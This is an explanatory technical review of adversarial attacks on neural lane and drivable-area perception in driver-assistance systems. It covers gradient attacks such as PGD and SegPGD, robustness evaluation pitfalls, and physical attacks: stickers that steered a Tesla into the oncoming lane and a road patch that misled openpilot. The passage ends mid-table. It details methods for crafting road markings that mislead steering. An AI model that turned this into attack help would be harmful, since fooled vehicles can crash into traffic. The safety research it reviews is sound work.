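# Safety assurance of camera-based lane and drivable-area perception under adversarial attack

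## How does a driving computer turn a camera image into a path?

Camera-based lane and drivable-area perception uses images of the road ahead to work out where the lane lines run and where the car may drive. Neural networks now do most of this work. Their output supports functions ranging from lane centring, a driver-assistance function that steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane, to driving with no human supervision. The networks make mistakes in rain, glare and tunnels, and researchers have shown that people can also cause mistakes deliberately by changing the road surface, the light or the image data. Safety assurance means arguing, with evidence, that the car stays acceptably safe despite these mistakes. That argument depends on what each stage of the system passes to the next.

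### From lens to steering

A frame begins as raw sensor readings. Each sensor pixel sits behind a colour filter, so it measures only part of the colour. An image signal processor estimates the rest, sets exposure and white balance, reduces noise and compresses the brightness range between deep shadow and glare to one that later software can use. Further software corrects lens distortion and shrinks the image. In *YOLOP*, for instance, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2021) shrank frames from 1280 by 720 pixels to 640 by 384 for their driving network, so a stripe of paint four pixels wide in the original becomes about two pixels wide.

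The network then performs semantic segmentation, which means assigning a class, such as "lane line" or "background", to every pixel. It computes a score for each class at each pixel, and the software picks the class with the highest score or applies a threshold. The result is a mask, an image-sized grid of labels. A further step groups the lane pixels into separate lines and fits a curve to each, commonly a second- or third-degree polynomial.

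To steer, the computer must convert pixel positions in the image into distances in metres. On a flat road, with a level camera at height h and a focal length of f pixels, a road point v pixels below the horizon is at distance Z = f·h / v. If f = 1,000 and h = 1.3 m, a point 50 pixels below the horizon is 26 m away, and a one-pixel error changes that estimate by about half a metre. At 10 pixels below the horizon, the distance is 130 m and a one-pixel error changes the estimate by 12 m or more. Hills, a heavy load in the boot and poor camera calibration all violate these assumptions.

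The software then tracks the lane lines over time. It shifts the curves from earlier frames to allow for the car's own motion and blends them with the new ones, often using a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. This lets it keep estimating the position of a line that a lorry hides for a few frames. Tracking greatly reduces the effect of a single bad frame, but an error that repeats in every frame still affects the estimate.

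The planner turns the tracked lines into a path and a speed. Sato and Chen, in *WIP*, a 2022 workshop paper on lane detectors under attack, connected several detectors to the steering control of openpilot 0.7.0, an old release of an open-source driver-assistance system. In their set-up, the desired path was the centre between the left and right lane lines. If the detector places the left line 40 cm too far to the right, the path moves 20 cm to the right. Model predictive control then produces the steering command. At each cycle, it computes a short sequence of steering actions that should keep the car near the path without jerking the wheel, carries out the first, and starts again with the next frame. If a system also has a drivable-area mask, the planner can use it to limit where the path may go. Some designs combine these stages. UniAD, a research model from 2023, joins perception, prediction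 and planning in one network.

How much safety depends on this chain varies with the level of automation, usually defined on a scale set by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, which is driver assistance and includes lane centring, the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road and must be ready to correct it at any moment. The driver may notice a drift towards the next lane and steer back. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. The person may look away but must take over on request, so the car first has to detect that something is wrong. At Level 4, the system must also handle the problem without human help inside its domain, including reaching a safe stop.

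### Lane lines and drivable area

The drivable area is the region that the perception system marks as road the car may use. It usually fills a large part of the image in a few connected pieces, bounded by kerbs, verges and other vehicles. *You Only Look at Once for Real-Time and Generic Multi-Task* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2023) points out that lane lines, by contrast, are numerous, long and narrow. Vehicles and snow can hide them, and their paint wears off, so a network has to infer much of a line from its visible fragments and the layout of the road.

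The drivable area is only part of the paved road. The oncoming lane has the same surface and texture as the car's own, so the network must use context to exclude it, and it sometimes fails even without an attack. Dat, Bao and Hung (2022) report in *HybridNets* that at crossroads their network sometimes broke up the lane lines and placed the drivable area on the other side of the road. The labels also leave out some information that a planner needs. BDD100K, the dataset of 100,000 US driving images behind most of the scores below, distinguishes directly drivable road from alternative lanes, but YOLOP and HybridNets merge the two. Ghasemzadeh and Dehghani (2026) argue in *AurigaNet* that a single label for all drivable pixels cannot separate parallel paths, and they train their network to output each region as its own instance.

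### Four families of lane detector

Labelling every pixel is only one way to find a lane line. Sato and Chen sort the neural detectors into four families.

Segmentation detectors produce the mask described above. The top three entries in the 2017 TuSimple challenge, a lane detection contest on highway images, all worked this way. The approach requires few assumptions about the shape of a line, but it has to classify every pixel, most of which are background, and it needs the separate step that extracts curves.

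Row-wise classification assumes that lane lines run roughly away from the car, so each line should appear at only one position in a given image row. The network only has to choose that position for each row, which allows smaller and faster models. However, the format cannot represent a line that curves enough to cross the same row twice.

Anchor-based detectors adapt a method from object detection. The network starts with a set of straight candidate lines, called anchors, and predicts sideways offsets that bend a candidate to fit the markings. Curve-fitting detectors directly output the parameters of the curve, such as the coefficients of a polynomial. They need so little computation that openpilot could run one on a smartphone-like device, but training data with many straight roads biases them towards straight lines.

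Sato and Chen's chosen examples have published accuracies on TuSimple of 96.53% for SCNN (segmentation), 95.87% for UltraFast (row-wise), 95.63% for LaneATT (anchors) and 88.62% for PolyLaneNet (curve-fitting). The top three are within one percentage point of each other, so accuracy on unattacked images gives little reason to choose between them. The approaches with the highest and lowest scores were both in use on the road when Sato and Chen wrote. A reverse-engineering study had found segmentation in the Tesla Model S, a production car, and openpilot used curve-fitting.

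### One encoder, three decoders

A car also has to detect other vehicles, and running a separate network for each task wastes time on a small computer. Multi-task networks share computation between tasks, and YOLOP is the standard example. Its encoder turns the image into feature maps and combines features from several scales. A feature map is a coarse grid in which each cell holds numbers that describe a patch of the scene. Three decoders use the shared features, one to draw boxes around vehicles, one to mark drivable area and one to mark lane lines.

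The two segmentation decoders have the same structure. Each receives a grid at one eighth of the image's width and height (80 by 48 cells, with 256 numbers per cell) and doubles the grid's width and height three times to match the 640 by 384 image. Each decoder then gives every pixel two scores, one for its class and one for background. Training minimises the summed errors of all three tasks, with an extra overlap term for the lane lines because they cover so few pixels.

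Wu and colleagues measured 24.4 milliseconds per frame for the joint network, against 45.3 for the three single-task versions run one after another. They describe the accuracy as close to that of single-task training. That is fair for the drivable area, which scores 91.5 against 92.0, but lane accuracy falls from 79.6% to 70.5%. In *YOLOPv2*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2022) treat the two tasks less alike. They attach the drivable-area decoder earlier in the network than the lane decoder, because they found that the later features made training harder and did not help with the drivable area. HybridNets instead uses one decoder for both.

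Because lane lines and drivable area are both predicted from the shared encoder's features, a disturbance that corrupts those features can spoil both at once. Safety assurance therefore cannot treat either output as an independent check on the other.

### What the scores measure

The usual score for a mask is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and the true region divided by their combined area. In pixel counts,

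IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP (true positives) are pixels of the class that the network found, FP (false positives) are pixels it marked wrongly, and FN (false negatives) are pixels it missed. Mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average over the classes. Correctly labelled background does not enter the IoU of a lane line, which is a good thing. In one BDD100K image that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RMT-PPAD*, analyse in detail, the lane labels cover 8,409 of 921,600 pixels. An empty mask would be right about 99.1% of the pixels and have a lane IoU of zero.

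Papers define "lane accuracy" differently. The RMT-PPAD paper traces YOLOP's 70.5% to a line of code that computes recall, TP / (TP + FN), which does not penalise false lane detections. Wang, Wu and Zhang instead average recall with the share of background labelled correctly, which raises YOLOP's score to 84.8%. Ghasemzadeh and Dehghani define accuracy as the share of all pixels labelled correctly and list 98.77% for AurigaNet beside YOLOP's 70.5%, but the two numbers probably measure different things.

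IoU is easier to compare between papers, though not perfectly comparable. The table gives clean scores, meaning scores on images that nobody has tampered with, in per cent. All come from BDD100K's 10,000 validation images because its test labels are not public. The newest entry, from *TwinMixing* (Do, Che and colleagues, 2026), is the large version of a lightweight network that does not detect vehicles. The paper does not state how wide its lane labels are, but it compares its scores with those from the older 2-pixel test.

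| Model | Source | Year | Drivable-area mIoU | Lane IoU, 2-pixel test labels | Lane IoU, widened test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOP | Wu and colleagues | 2021 | 91.5 | 26.2 | 44.0 |
| HybridNets | Dat and colleagues | 2022 | 90.5 | 31.6 | 52.0 |
| YOLOPv2 | Han and colleagues | 2022 | 93.2 | 27.25 | – |
| RMT-PPAD | Wang and colleagues | 2025 | 92.6 | – | 56.8 |
| TwinMixing (large) | Do and colleagues | 2026 | 92.8 | 34.2 | – |

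The last column comes from the RMT-PPAD paper, which also reran the older models. YOLOP's drivable-area mIoU was 89.0 there rather than 91.5, so differences of a point or two between papers mean little.

Much of the gap between a lane IoU near 30% and a drivable-area mIoU above 90% comes from a mismatch in the width of the lane labels. YOLOP, HybridNets and YOLOPv2 were all trained on lane lines drawn 8 pixels wide, then scored against lines drawn 2 pixels wide. A network that reproduces its training labels perfectly gets 2 pixels right and 6 wrong across each line, an IoU of 25%. In the RMT-PPAD sample image, where some test lines are 3 pixels wide or slanted, the perfect 8-pixel mask reaches 37%. The mismatch can also reverse a ranking. On that image, the network that visibly traced the lanes better scored 23%, while its rival scored 26%. After RMT-PPAD widened the test labels, the pixel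 counts give 59% for the better tracer and 51% for its rival.

The drivable-area figure is higher partly because it averages the IoU for drivable area with the IoU for background, which is easier to identify, whereas the lane figure covers lane pixels only. Ghasemzadeh and Dehghani list YOLOP's IoU for the drivable class alone as 84.5%. Averaging that with a background IoU of 98.5% would give exactly the published 91.5%, which is very likely where the number comes from.

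A small sideways shift lowers the intersection over union (IoU) of a thin shape much more than that of a wide one. If a line 8 pixels wide shifts by 2 pixels, the overlap is 6 pixels out of a combined 10, an IoU of 60%. If a road region 400 pixels wide shifts by the same amount, the IoU is still 99%. IoU does not measure how much such a loss matters to the car.

Average scores also hide differences between driving conditions. For the base version of TwinMixing, lane IoU drops from 35.1% in daytime images to 28.9% in tunnels, while drivable-area mIoU drops from 93.2% to 89.8%. An attack experiment on daytime images therefore starts from a higher baseline than one on tunnel images would.

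### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input designed to make a model fail. In the simplest digital form, the attacker adds a pattern δ to an image x, searching for the δ that maximizes the error L(f(x + δ), y) without changing any pixel by more than a small limit ε. Here f is the network and y is the correct labelling. Unlike bad weather or sensor noise, the perturbation is chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses. An adversarial patch can change pixels by any amount, but only within one region, and is usually something the attacker can print and place in the scene.

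A result about an attack means little without its threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants to achieve. In the Dirty Road Patch attack, one of the attacks Sato and Chen tested, the attacker has complete knowledge of the lane detector and wants to make the car leave its lane. The attacker can change only a patch of the road surface, using shades of grey so that the patch looks like dirt.

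An attacker with this complete knowledge has white-box access and can use the model's internals to calculate how each pixel should change to increase the error. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs, or prepare the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. Repeated queries can still let a black-box attacker estimate the result of the same calculation, as Sato and Chen did for a black-box version of the road patch. Keeping a production model secret gives only limited protection. The code for openpilot is public, and the study of the Tesla Model S recovered the type of the car's lane detector from the car itself.

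## How do small pixel changes make a segmentation network fail?

An attacker with white-box access can break a segmentation network with almost the same calculation that its developers used to train it. Training needs a loss function, a number that measures how wrong the output is. For segmentation, the usual choice is the cross-entropy averaged over all N pixels,

L = (1/N) Σ −log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class at pixel i. The loss is zero if every pᵢ is 1, and it grows without limit as any of them approaches 0. During training, the software computes how much L would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. This set of slopes is the gradient, and the software uses it to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. The attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient with respect to the pixel values, and adjusts the pixels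 so that the loss rises.

In a car, a digital attack requires a way to alter the image data after the camera has recorded it. Such attacks are also useful where nobody has that access, because they measure how small a change to the image can turn a correct output into a wrong one.

### One step or many

Most of the experiments below set the perturbation limit ε to 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A standard image stores each colour channel as an integer from 0 to 255, so the attack can change each channel of a pixel by at most 8 levels in either direction.

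The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses up this allowance in one step. A small perturbation δ raises the loss by roughly Σ gⱼδⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient for pixel value j. The sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

If an attacker shifts every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the network's loss, the loss rises by about ε Σ|gⱼ|, where gⱼ is the gradient of the loss with respect to value j. A colour image of 640 by 384 pixels has 737,280 values, so many tiny effects can add up to a large one. Random noise of the same size does much less damage because its effects mostly cancel out.

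This estimate only holds close to the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))).

Here f is the network, y is the correct labelling, and Proj moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. An attacker who wants a particular wrong output, such as a misplaced lane line, replaces y with the desired labels and lowers the loss instead of raising it.

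Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, ran PGD with ε = 8/255 and steps of about 2.5 grey levels on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street images. Ten steps cut the mIoU of PSPNet, a research network from 2017, from 73.98% to 0.96%. The number of steps matters more when developers have tried to harden the network. A PSPNet trained on three-step PGD images, a method called adversarial training, kept an mIoU of 28.79% after ten steps, 17.3% after 20, 9.29% after 40 and 3.95% after 100. The ten-step score is about seven times the 100-step score, so a test that stopped at ten steps would have overstated the network's robustness.

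Researchers disagree about whether people can see these changes. Gu and colleagues call them imperceptible, while Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, put the visibility threshold at about 0.015, or 4 grey levels. Visibility hardly matters in a digital attack on a car, since nobody inspects the frames before the network processes them.

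Some attacks fix the amount of damage and search for the smallest perturbation that causes it. Halmosi and Jelasity applied one such attack, ALMAProx, to a normally trained PSPNet and a randomly chosen image. A change of at most 0.0011, or 0.28 of a grey level, made the network misclassify 99.18% of the pixels. Rounding the image to whole grey levels would erase the attack, so it is useless in practice, but it shows how small a change can make a correct mask almost entirely wrong.

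### Thousands of predictions share one perturbation

An image classifier makes one prediction per image, and raising its loss brings the attacker closer to changing that prediction. A segmentation network makes a prediction for every pixel, so a single perturbation has to change as many predictions as possible. YOLOP, with its 640 by 384 output, makes 245,760 predictions per task.

An attack that maximizes the average cross-entropy loss can use much of its perturbation on pixels that are already misclassified, because their loss can keep rising. When the correct class at a pixel has probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's score has size 1 − p. A correctly labelled pixel with p = 0.9 therefore contributes a slope of 0.1, while a misclassified pixel with p = 0.01 contributes 0.99, about ten times as much. After a few steps, the misclassified pixels can dominate the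 gradient.

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues propose, gives the two groups of pixels different weights:

L = (1 − λ)/N · Σ(loss of correct pixels) + λ/N · Σ(loss of wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1)/2T,

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. At the first step λ is 0, so only the pixels that are still correct count. At step 11 of 20, a correct pixel has three times the weight of a wrong one, and by the last step the weights are almost equal. Ignoring the wrong pixels throughout works less well because some of them become correct again. Gu and colleagues compared SegPGD with PGD on eight models, four of them adversarially trained, and SegPGD reached a lower mIoU in the same number of steps.

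### Spreading from uncertain pixels

SegPGD treats all correctly classified pixels alike, although some are much easier to flip than others. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, identify the easy ones by the network's confidence (the probability of its top class). When they attacked only pixels with a confidence of 1, they achieved very little. They also argue that the network uses neighbouring pixels and the wider scene to correct isolated errors, so the attacker needs to disturb whole regions.

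Their attack, EroSeg, begins with correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below 0.8. The threshold then rises with each step t according to

τₜ = 1 − 0.2 · e^(−0.8t),

which gives 0.91 after one step, 0.96 after two and 0.98 after three. The attack thus spreads from uncertain pixels, which tend to lie at object edges, in complicated textures or on small objects, into the more stable areas around them. EroSeg also gives foreground pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3.

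Song and colleagues tested the attack on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. Ten steps of the attack reduced the mIoU of PSPNet and DeepLabv3, another research network from 2017, to below 3%. Ten steps of ordinary PGD reduced it to 8.11% and 8.60%, respectively.

If the same pattern holds on the road, lane lines are vulnerable to small pixel changes. In a line 8 pixels wide, every pixel is close to an edge, and the network's predictions for distant or worn parts are probably among its least certain. Song and colleagues did not test lane lines, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

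### One pattern for every frame

PGD computes a new perturbation for every image. At YOLOP's 24.4 milliseconds per frame, the 100 forward passes of a 100-step attack would take about 2.4 seconds, not counting the time to compute gradients. A car at 100 km/h travels 67 metres in that time, and the perturbation would be ready long after the frame it was meant for.

A universal perturbation avoids the delay because the attacker computes it in advance. The attacker finds a single δ that raises the average loss over many images, then adds it to every frame. Metzen and colleagues studied such patterns for segmentation in 2017, and Kang and colleagues designed patterns in 2020 to work against several networks. Gu and colleagues expect a universal pattern to be weaker than one made for a specific image, because the same δ has to work on all images, but they did not measure the difference. The universal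 pattern could still be more dangerous for a car, because lane tracking gives little protection against an error that repeats in every frame.

Early results suggested that black-box attacks prepared on a different network would rarely work. In 2017, Xie and colleagues found that their adversarial images transferred poorly between segmentation networks, and in 2018, Arnab and colleagues found that such images lost much of their effect after rescaling and other transformations. Gu and colleagues developed a method in 2021 that made the images transfer better, so they no longer consider poor transfer a reliable protection.

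### A small square can spoil the rest of the image

A localised perturbation changes only the pixels inside a chosen region. The altered image is x + M·δ, where the mask M is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. Unlike an adversarial patch, a localised perturbation keeps every change within ε.

Changing pixels in one small area of an image can make a segmentation network mislabel pixels outside that area. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues tested 14 segmentation networks on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, published online in September 2025. They perturbed a 100 by 100 pixel square at the centre of each image and scored only the pixels outside it. For SegFormer, a transformer network, accuracy outside the square fell from 0.73 to 0.25 with ε = 16/255 and to 0.17 with ε = 32/255.

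Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute this to global attention, which combines information from all parts of the image in a transformer, so a few corrupted features at the centre can influence predictions anywhere. Convolutional layers combine information from a limited neighbourhood, and DeepLabv3 with a convolutional backbone lost much less accuracy. PSPNet, which is convolutional but also gathers context from across the image, lost a lot of accuracy when the square grew to 200 by 200 pixels. Moving that larger square to the bottom-left corner reduced PSPNet's relative loss of accuracy by only about 0.06.

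Small pixel changes are a particular concern for drivable-area perception because the network relies on context to exclude the oncoming lane. A change in one part of the image can therefore alter predictions far from it.

The ranking of the networks reversed in tests with natural disturbances. With the heaviest Gaussian noise over half the image, the larger SegFormer labelled 42.2% of the noisy pixels correctly, compared with 10.1% to 22.4% for the convolutional networks. A manufacturer that chose a network for its performance under sensor noise could therefore end up with the one most vulnerable to a localised attack.

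The attacked scores combine several perturbations. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attacked each image three times in the same square, aiming each new attack only at pixels the earlier ones had not flipped. They counted a pixel as wrong if any attack had flipped it, so no single altered image produces all of these errors. For SegFormer with the larger square, one attack removed about 60% of the accuracy outside the square, and five attacks together removed about 95%. The combined figure is a good estimate of how many pixels are vulnerable, but the single-attack figure is a better guide to the errors a planner would face, because the planner receives one mask per frame.

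The researchers repeated the attacks because attacking all classes at once gave much the same result as attacking the road class alone, perhaps because road covers most of the image. Lane labels, by contrast, covered less than 1% of the pixels in the BDD100K image discussed earlier. They would contribute little to a loss averaged over every pixel, so a test that relies on such a loss could make lane perception look more robust than it is.

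### How tests overestimate robustness

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, because a stronger attack may exist. Any score measured under attack is therefore an upper limit on the network's score under the worst possible attack. For example, Gu and colleagues tested the PSPNet version of DDC-AT, an adversarially trained model from 2021, on Cityscapes and measured an mIoU of 24.40% after ten steps of PGD and 12.97% after 100. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) later reported 0.01% for the published model under a larger set of attacks.

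They re-evaluated 22 models trained to be robust. Twenty were versions of PSPNet and DeepLabv3 trained in different ways on Cityscapes or PASCAL VOC. The other two came from Croce and colleagues (2023) and used a newer architecture. They ran ten attacks on each image with ε = 8/255 and counted only the most damaging result. Two attacks were new and used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of its steps. Four made up an existing set called SEA and used different loss functions, including a reweighted one like SegPGD's. The remaining four searched for a minimal perturbation, which the researchers then clipped to ε.

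The table gives Halmosi and colleagues' results, in per cent, for DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes before and after the attacks. "Half" and "all" refer to the share of adversarial images in each training batch.

| Training | Pixel accuracy | Dataset mIoU | Per-image mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.08 → 0.00 | 66.96 → 0.00 | 51.18 → 0.00 |
| DDC-AT (half) | 92.78 → 0.04 | 64.01 → 0.04 | 49.63 → 0.02 |
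| SegPGD (half) | 91.83 → 0.00 | 59.87 → 0.00 | 45.91 → 0.00 |
| PGD (all) | 84.69 → 48.38 | 34.79 → 15.73 | 33.37 → 15.86 |
| SegPGD (all) | 84.04 → 68.76 | 33.32 → 20.72 | 32.68 → 21.82 |

The models trained on half-adversarial batches were no more robust than the normal model. Training only on adversarial images gave some protection but halved the dataset mIoU on clean images. However, the SegPGD rows come from models that Halmosi and colleagues trained themselves with the published code, because Gu and colleagues had not released their trained models.

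One attack is not enough to test a model's robustness. An attack called DAG, run with small steps, reduced DDC-AT's per-image mIoU only from 49.63% to 45.29%, so the model would have looked robust if tested with DAG alone. One of the new Adam attacks reduced it to 0.64%, and the full set of attacks reduced it to 0.02%. Halmosi and Jelasity had already concluded in 2023 that DDC-AT only obscures its gradients, making them less useful to an attacker without removing the underlying weakness.

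No single attack was strongest against every model. Against the model trained entirely on PGD images, an attack from the SEA set was the strongest, leaving 17.15%, compared with 20.66% for the Adam attack with plain cross-entropy. Against the model trained entirely on SegPGD images, the Adam attack was stronger than the same SEA attack, leaving 23.11% compared with 25.14%. The reweighted loss was not always stronger than plain cross-entropy. On the normal model it left 1.73%, while plain cross-entropy with Adam left 1.39%. Those two attacks also use different optimisers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weighting.

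The choice of score can also hide failures. Pixel accuracy favours large classes. The SegPGD model in the last row of the table still labels 68.76% of pixels correctly under attack, but its dataset mIoU is only 20.72%. The effect is extreme for lane lines, as the earlier empty-mask example showed.

Dataset mIoU can stay high when an attack erases small objects, because it is usually calculated by adding up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of each class over all images before dividing. Suppose nine images each contain an object of 100 pixels and a tenth contains one of 10,000 pixels. If an attack erases the nine small objects and leaves the large one intact, the dataset IoU for the class is still 10,000/10,900, or 92%, while the average of the ten per-image IoUs is 10%.

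Halmosi and colleagues found this pattern in the models from Croce and colleagues, the best in their comparison. On PASCAL VOC, attacks lowered the dataset mIoU of the larger of the two models from 73.53% to 32.66%. When they averaged image by image and ignored the background, the score fell from 43.48% to 7.51%. In their example images, the attacks removed small birds completely from the predicted segmentation but left most of a large bird.

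On Cityscapes, the table shows similar results under attack for the two ways of averaging, so the evidence for this size effect comes mainly from photographs with few objects. The effect could still matter for lanes. Frames with long, clear lines contribute most of the pixels to a dataset-wide lane IoU, so an attack that succeeded only in frames with a few worn dashes would hardly lower that score.

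Song and colleagues (2026) report that training with EroSeg makes networks more robust, with mIoU of up to 25.41% on Cityscapes under 20-step PGD. However, they tested the trained models only with 10- and 20-step PGD and one older attack, CW. Their training also combines clean and adversarial images, as did the methods that scored almost zero in the 2024 re-evaluation. Until someone tests the models against a broader set of attacks, the reported scores are best read as upper limits.

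### Two tasks on one encoder

All of these experiments attacked networks with a single task. In a network with a shared encoder, such as YOLOP, an attack on one task may also damage the other. Call the lane loss L₁ and the drivable-area loss L₂. A one-step attack on the lane lines changes the drivable-area loss by approximately

ΔL₂ ≈ ε Σ sign(∂L₁/∂xⱼ) · ∂L₂/∂xⱼ.

The attack damages both outputs if the two gradients mostly have the same sign. If the gradients are unrelated, the terms largely cancel and the drivable-area output may stay accurate. An attacker who wants to damage both outputs can raise L₁ + L₂ directly.

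An attacker can also target the encoder without using a decoder. Halmosi and Jelasity's CIRA attack does this by pushing the encoder's final features towards a random direction. CIRA was about as successful as PGD and needed less computation because it ran only the encoder. In a shared encoder, such an attack would probably harm every task that depends on those features, but Halmosi and Jelasity used a single-task PSPNet and so did not measure this effect.

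Training on several tasks might instead push the encoder towards features that are harder to disturb. Klingner and colleagues reported in 2020 that adding depth estimation made a segmentation network more robust, but according to Gu and colleagues, a strong attack still fools that network completely. Halmosi and colleagues consider multi-task training promising but point out that nobody knows how well it carries over to other tasks and datasets, or how many tasks it would take.

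None of these attack studies tests lane-line and drivable-area heads together on BDD100K. Their street images come from Cityscapes, which labels lane markings as road and does not separate the car's own lane from oncoming ones. The near-zero scores give strong reason to suspect that networks like YOLOP are just as fragile, but they do not show whether the lane lines or the drivable area would fail first, or how often both would fail in the same frame. To find out, researchers would need to run several attacks on the lane-line loss, the drivable-area loss and their sum, and score both masks on each perturbed frame.

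## How can markings, patches and shadows on the road mislead lane detection?

An attacker can mislead a lane detector without access to the car's computer by putting a sticker, a patch or a shadow on the road for the camera to record. The attacker cannot control individual pixels this way, and the change has to keep working as the car drives towards it.

### What a pattern on the road has to survive

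Distance alone changes how a marking looks in the image. With the example camera described earlier (focal length 1,000 pixels, height 1.3 m), a strip 1 cm wide and 1.5 m long, laid along the road, appears about 0.7 pixels wide and 8 pixels tall when its near end is 15 m away. At 5 m, it appears 2 pixels wide and 60 pixels tall. Fine detail that fools a network at 5 m may therefore blur into plain grey at 15 m. The viewing angle also changes if the car is off-centre, and sun, cloud and headlights change the contrast. Printers do not reproduce every shade exactly, and the camera adjusts its exposure.

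The pattern must also work in many successive frames. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Dirty Road Can Attack* that one wrong frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm at 45 mph (72 km/h). The cars in their experiments can change the steering angle by at most 0.25° every 10 milliseconds, and a new camera frame arrives every 50 milliseconds, so one wrong frame can add at most 1.25°.

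Errors in the same direction add up quickly, because each new steering change acts on a car that is already turning. If every frame adds another 1.25° and the car responds at once, the sideways movement after n frames is roughly

0.3 mm × (1² + 2² + … + n²).

A car in the centre of a 3.6 m highway lane has to move 0.735 m to touch the line. By this formula that takes 19 frames, or just under a second.

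Once the attack steers the car to the right, later frames show the road from further right, so the pattern also has to work when seen from positions the car would not otherwise have reached.

### Stickers and a production Tesla

In *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), Jing, Tang and colleagues from Tencent's Keen Security Lab and two universities tested a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. They call their attack black-box because they did not know the lane detector's internal workings, but they reverse-engineered the car's software so that they could feed altered camera images to the detector and read its output. An ordinary owner could not easily do that, although the finished attack needs only stickers.

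Their search program added small bright strips to camera images and gave high scores to strips that produced a strong false lane line but were hard for a person to see. The program defined each strip by its real size and position, so the researchers could copy it onto the ground. For five scenes, the best strips averaged 2 cm by 93 cm and were only 7 to 28 grey levels brighter than the road.

The team then laid white stickers 1 cm wide on real ground and recorded the detector's output while driving towards them from 15 m to 3 m away. A single straight sticker produced a false line over a large part of that range, in both bright and dark surroundings. Stickers rotated by 15° or 30° produced a weaker false line.

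In the driving test, the car approached a crossroads, where the painted lines stop. The detector had correctly identified the centre line as the left edge of the lane. At the crossroads, it detected the stickers as a lane line, and the car swerved left to follow them. The detector then identified the real centre line as the right edge of the lane, so the car continued in the oncoming lane, 5.1 m from where it should have been.

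Jing and colleagues argue that a driver could not have reacted, because at about 40 km/h the swerve took only 0.918 seconds. The swerve very likely took longer, because moving 5.1 m sideways in that time from a straight course requires a constant sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can usually provide. A longer swerve weakens the argument about the driver but not the finding that the car followed the stickers.

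Sato and Chen also object in their 2022 workshop paper that the test took place outside the system's operational design domain, because lane centring is generally not designed for junctions without lane lines. Tesla confirmed that the stickers could change the car's behaviour, stressed that drivers must pay full attention, and did not mention a plan to fix the problem.

This is strong evidence about one production car with 2018 software, but finding out how a Tesla sold today would respond would require testing its current software.

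### A dirty patch and openpilot

Sato and colleagues attacked openpilot on roads with normal lane lines, which are within its design domain. Their grey Dirty Road Patch looks like a stained road repair. The optimiser must keep the stains darker than the lane lines and redraw any real line that the patch covers, so the lane looks the same to a human driver.

The attack is white-box, and the attacker first records camera frames by driving the same type of car along the target road. Those frames show the road from a normal path, but the attack requires the view from a car that is already drifting. Sato and colleagues therefore predicted the car's movement with a simple motion model and warped each recorded frame to the new viewpoint.

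The attack cannot use gradients to optimise the steering angle directly, because the steering software contains steps through which a gradient cannot pass back to the image. Instead, it optimises a substitute function that rewards the patch for bending the detected lane lines to one side, since the car will then follow the bend.

They counted an attack as successful if the car moved 0.735 m sideways on a highway, or 0.285 m on a local road, in less than 2.5 seconds, which they took as the average driver reaction time. Across 80 scenarios from real driving recordings, at least 97.5% of attacks succeeded. The average time to success was at most 0.903 seconds, close to the estimate above of just under a second.

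These results come from recorded images altered by software, with no patch on the road itself. In a separate simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. The team also injected a recorded attack into a real car, which hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials with automatic emergency braking on. Those trials tested how the car responds after a successful attack, not whether a full-size patch would fool its camera on a real road.

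The patch's size is a practical obstacle, because an attacker would have to lay it on a road in use. In their later comparison of detectors, Sato and Chen used a patch of the same size, 5.4 m wide and 36 m long, which is wider than a highway lane.

Sato and colleagues call openpilot a production system because people drive with it on public roads. They tested the patch on a version of this open-source software from around 2020, not on a carmaker's own lane centring. The result gives carmakers a reason to test their systems, but the 97.5% figure does not apply to those systems.

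### Four detector families and a plain white line

*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) compared one detector from each of the four families, all connected to openpilot's steering control. It tested attacks to the left and to the right in each of 20 highway recordings, for a total of 40 scenarios.

Researchers used three attacks: a white-box road patch, a black-box version of that patch, and a plain white line on the road. A search program set the line's start, end and width using only the detector's output.

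The four detectors produce different kinds of output, so the researchers needed a common target. They averaged the positions of all detected lines, weighted by the detector's confidence in each, and pushed that average to one side of the image.

The table gives the share of scenarios in which the car moved more than 0.735 m in the intended direction within 2.5 seconds. The "no attack" column gives the share in which the car strayed that far from the human driver's path.

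| Detector | Family | No attack | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | Anchor-based | 20% | 78% | 53% | 90% |
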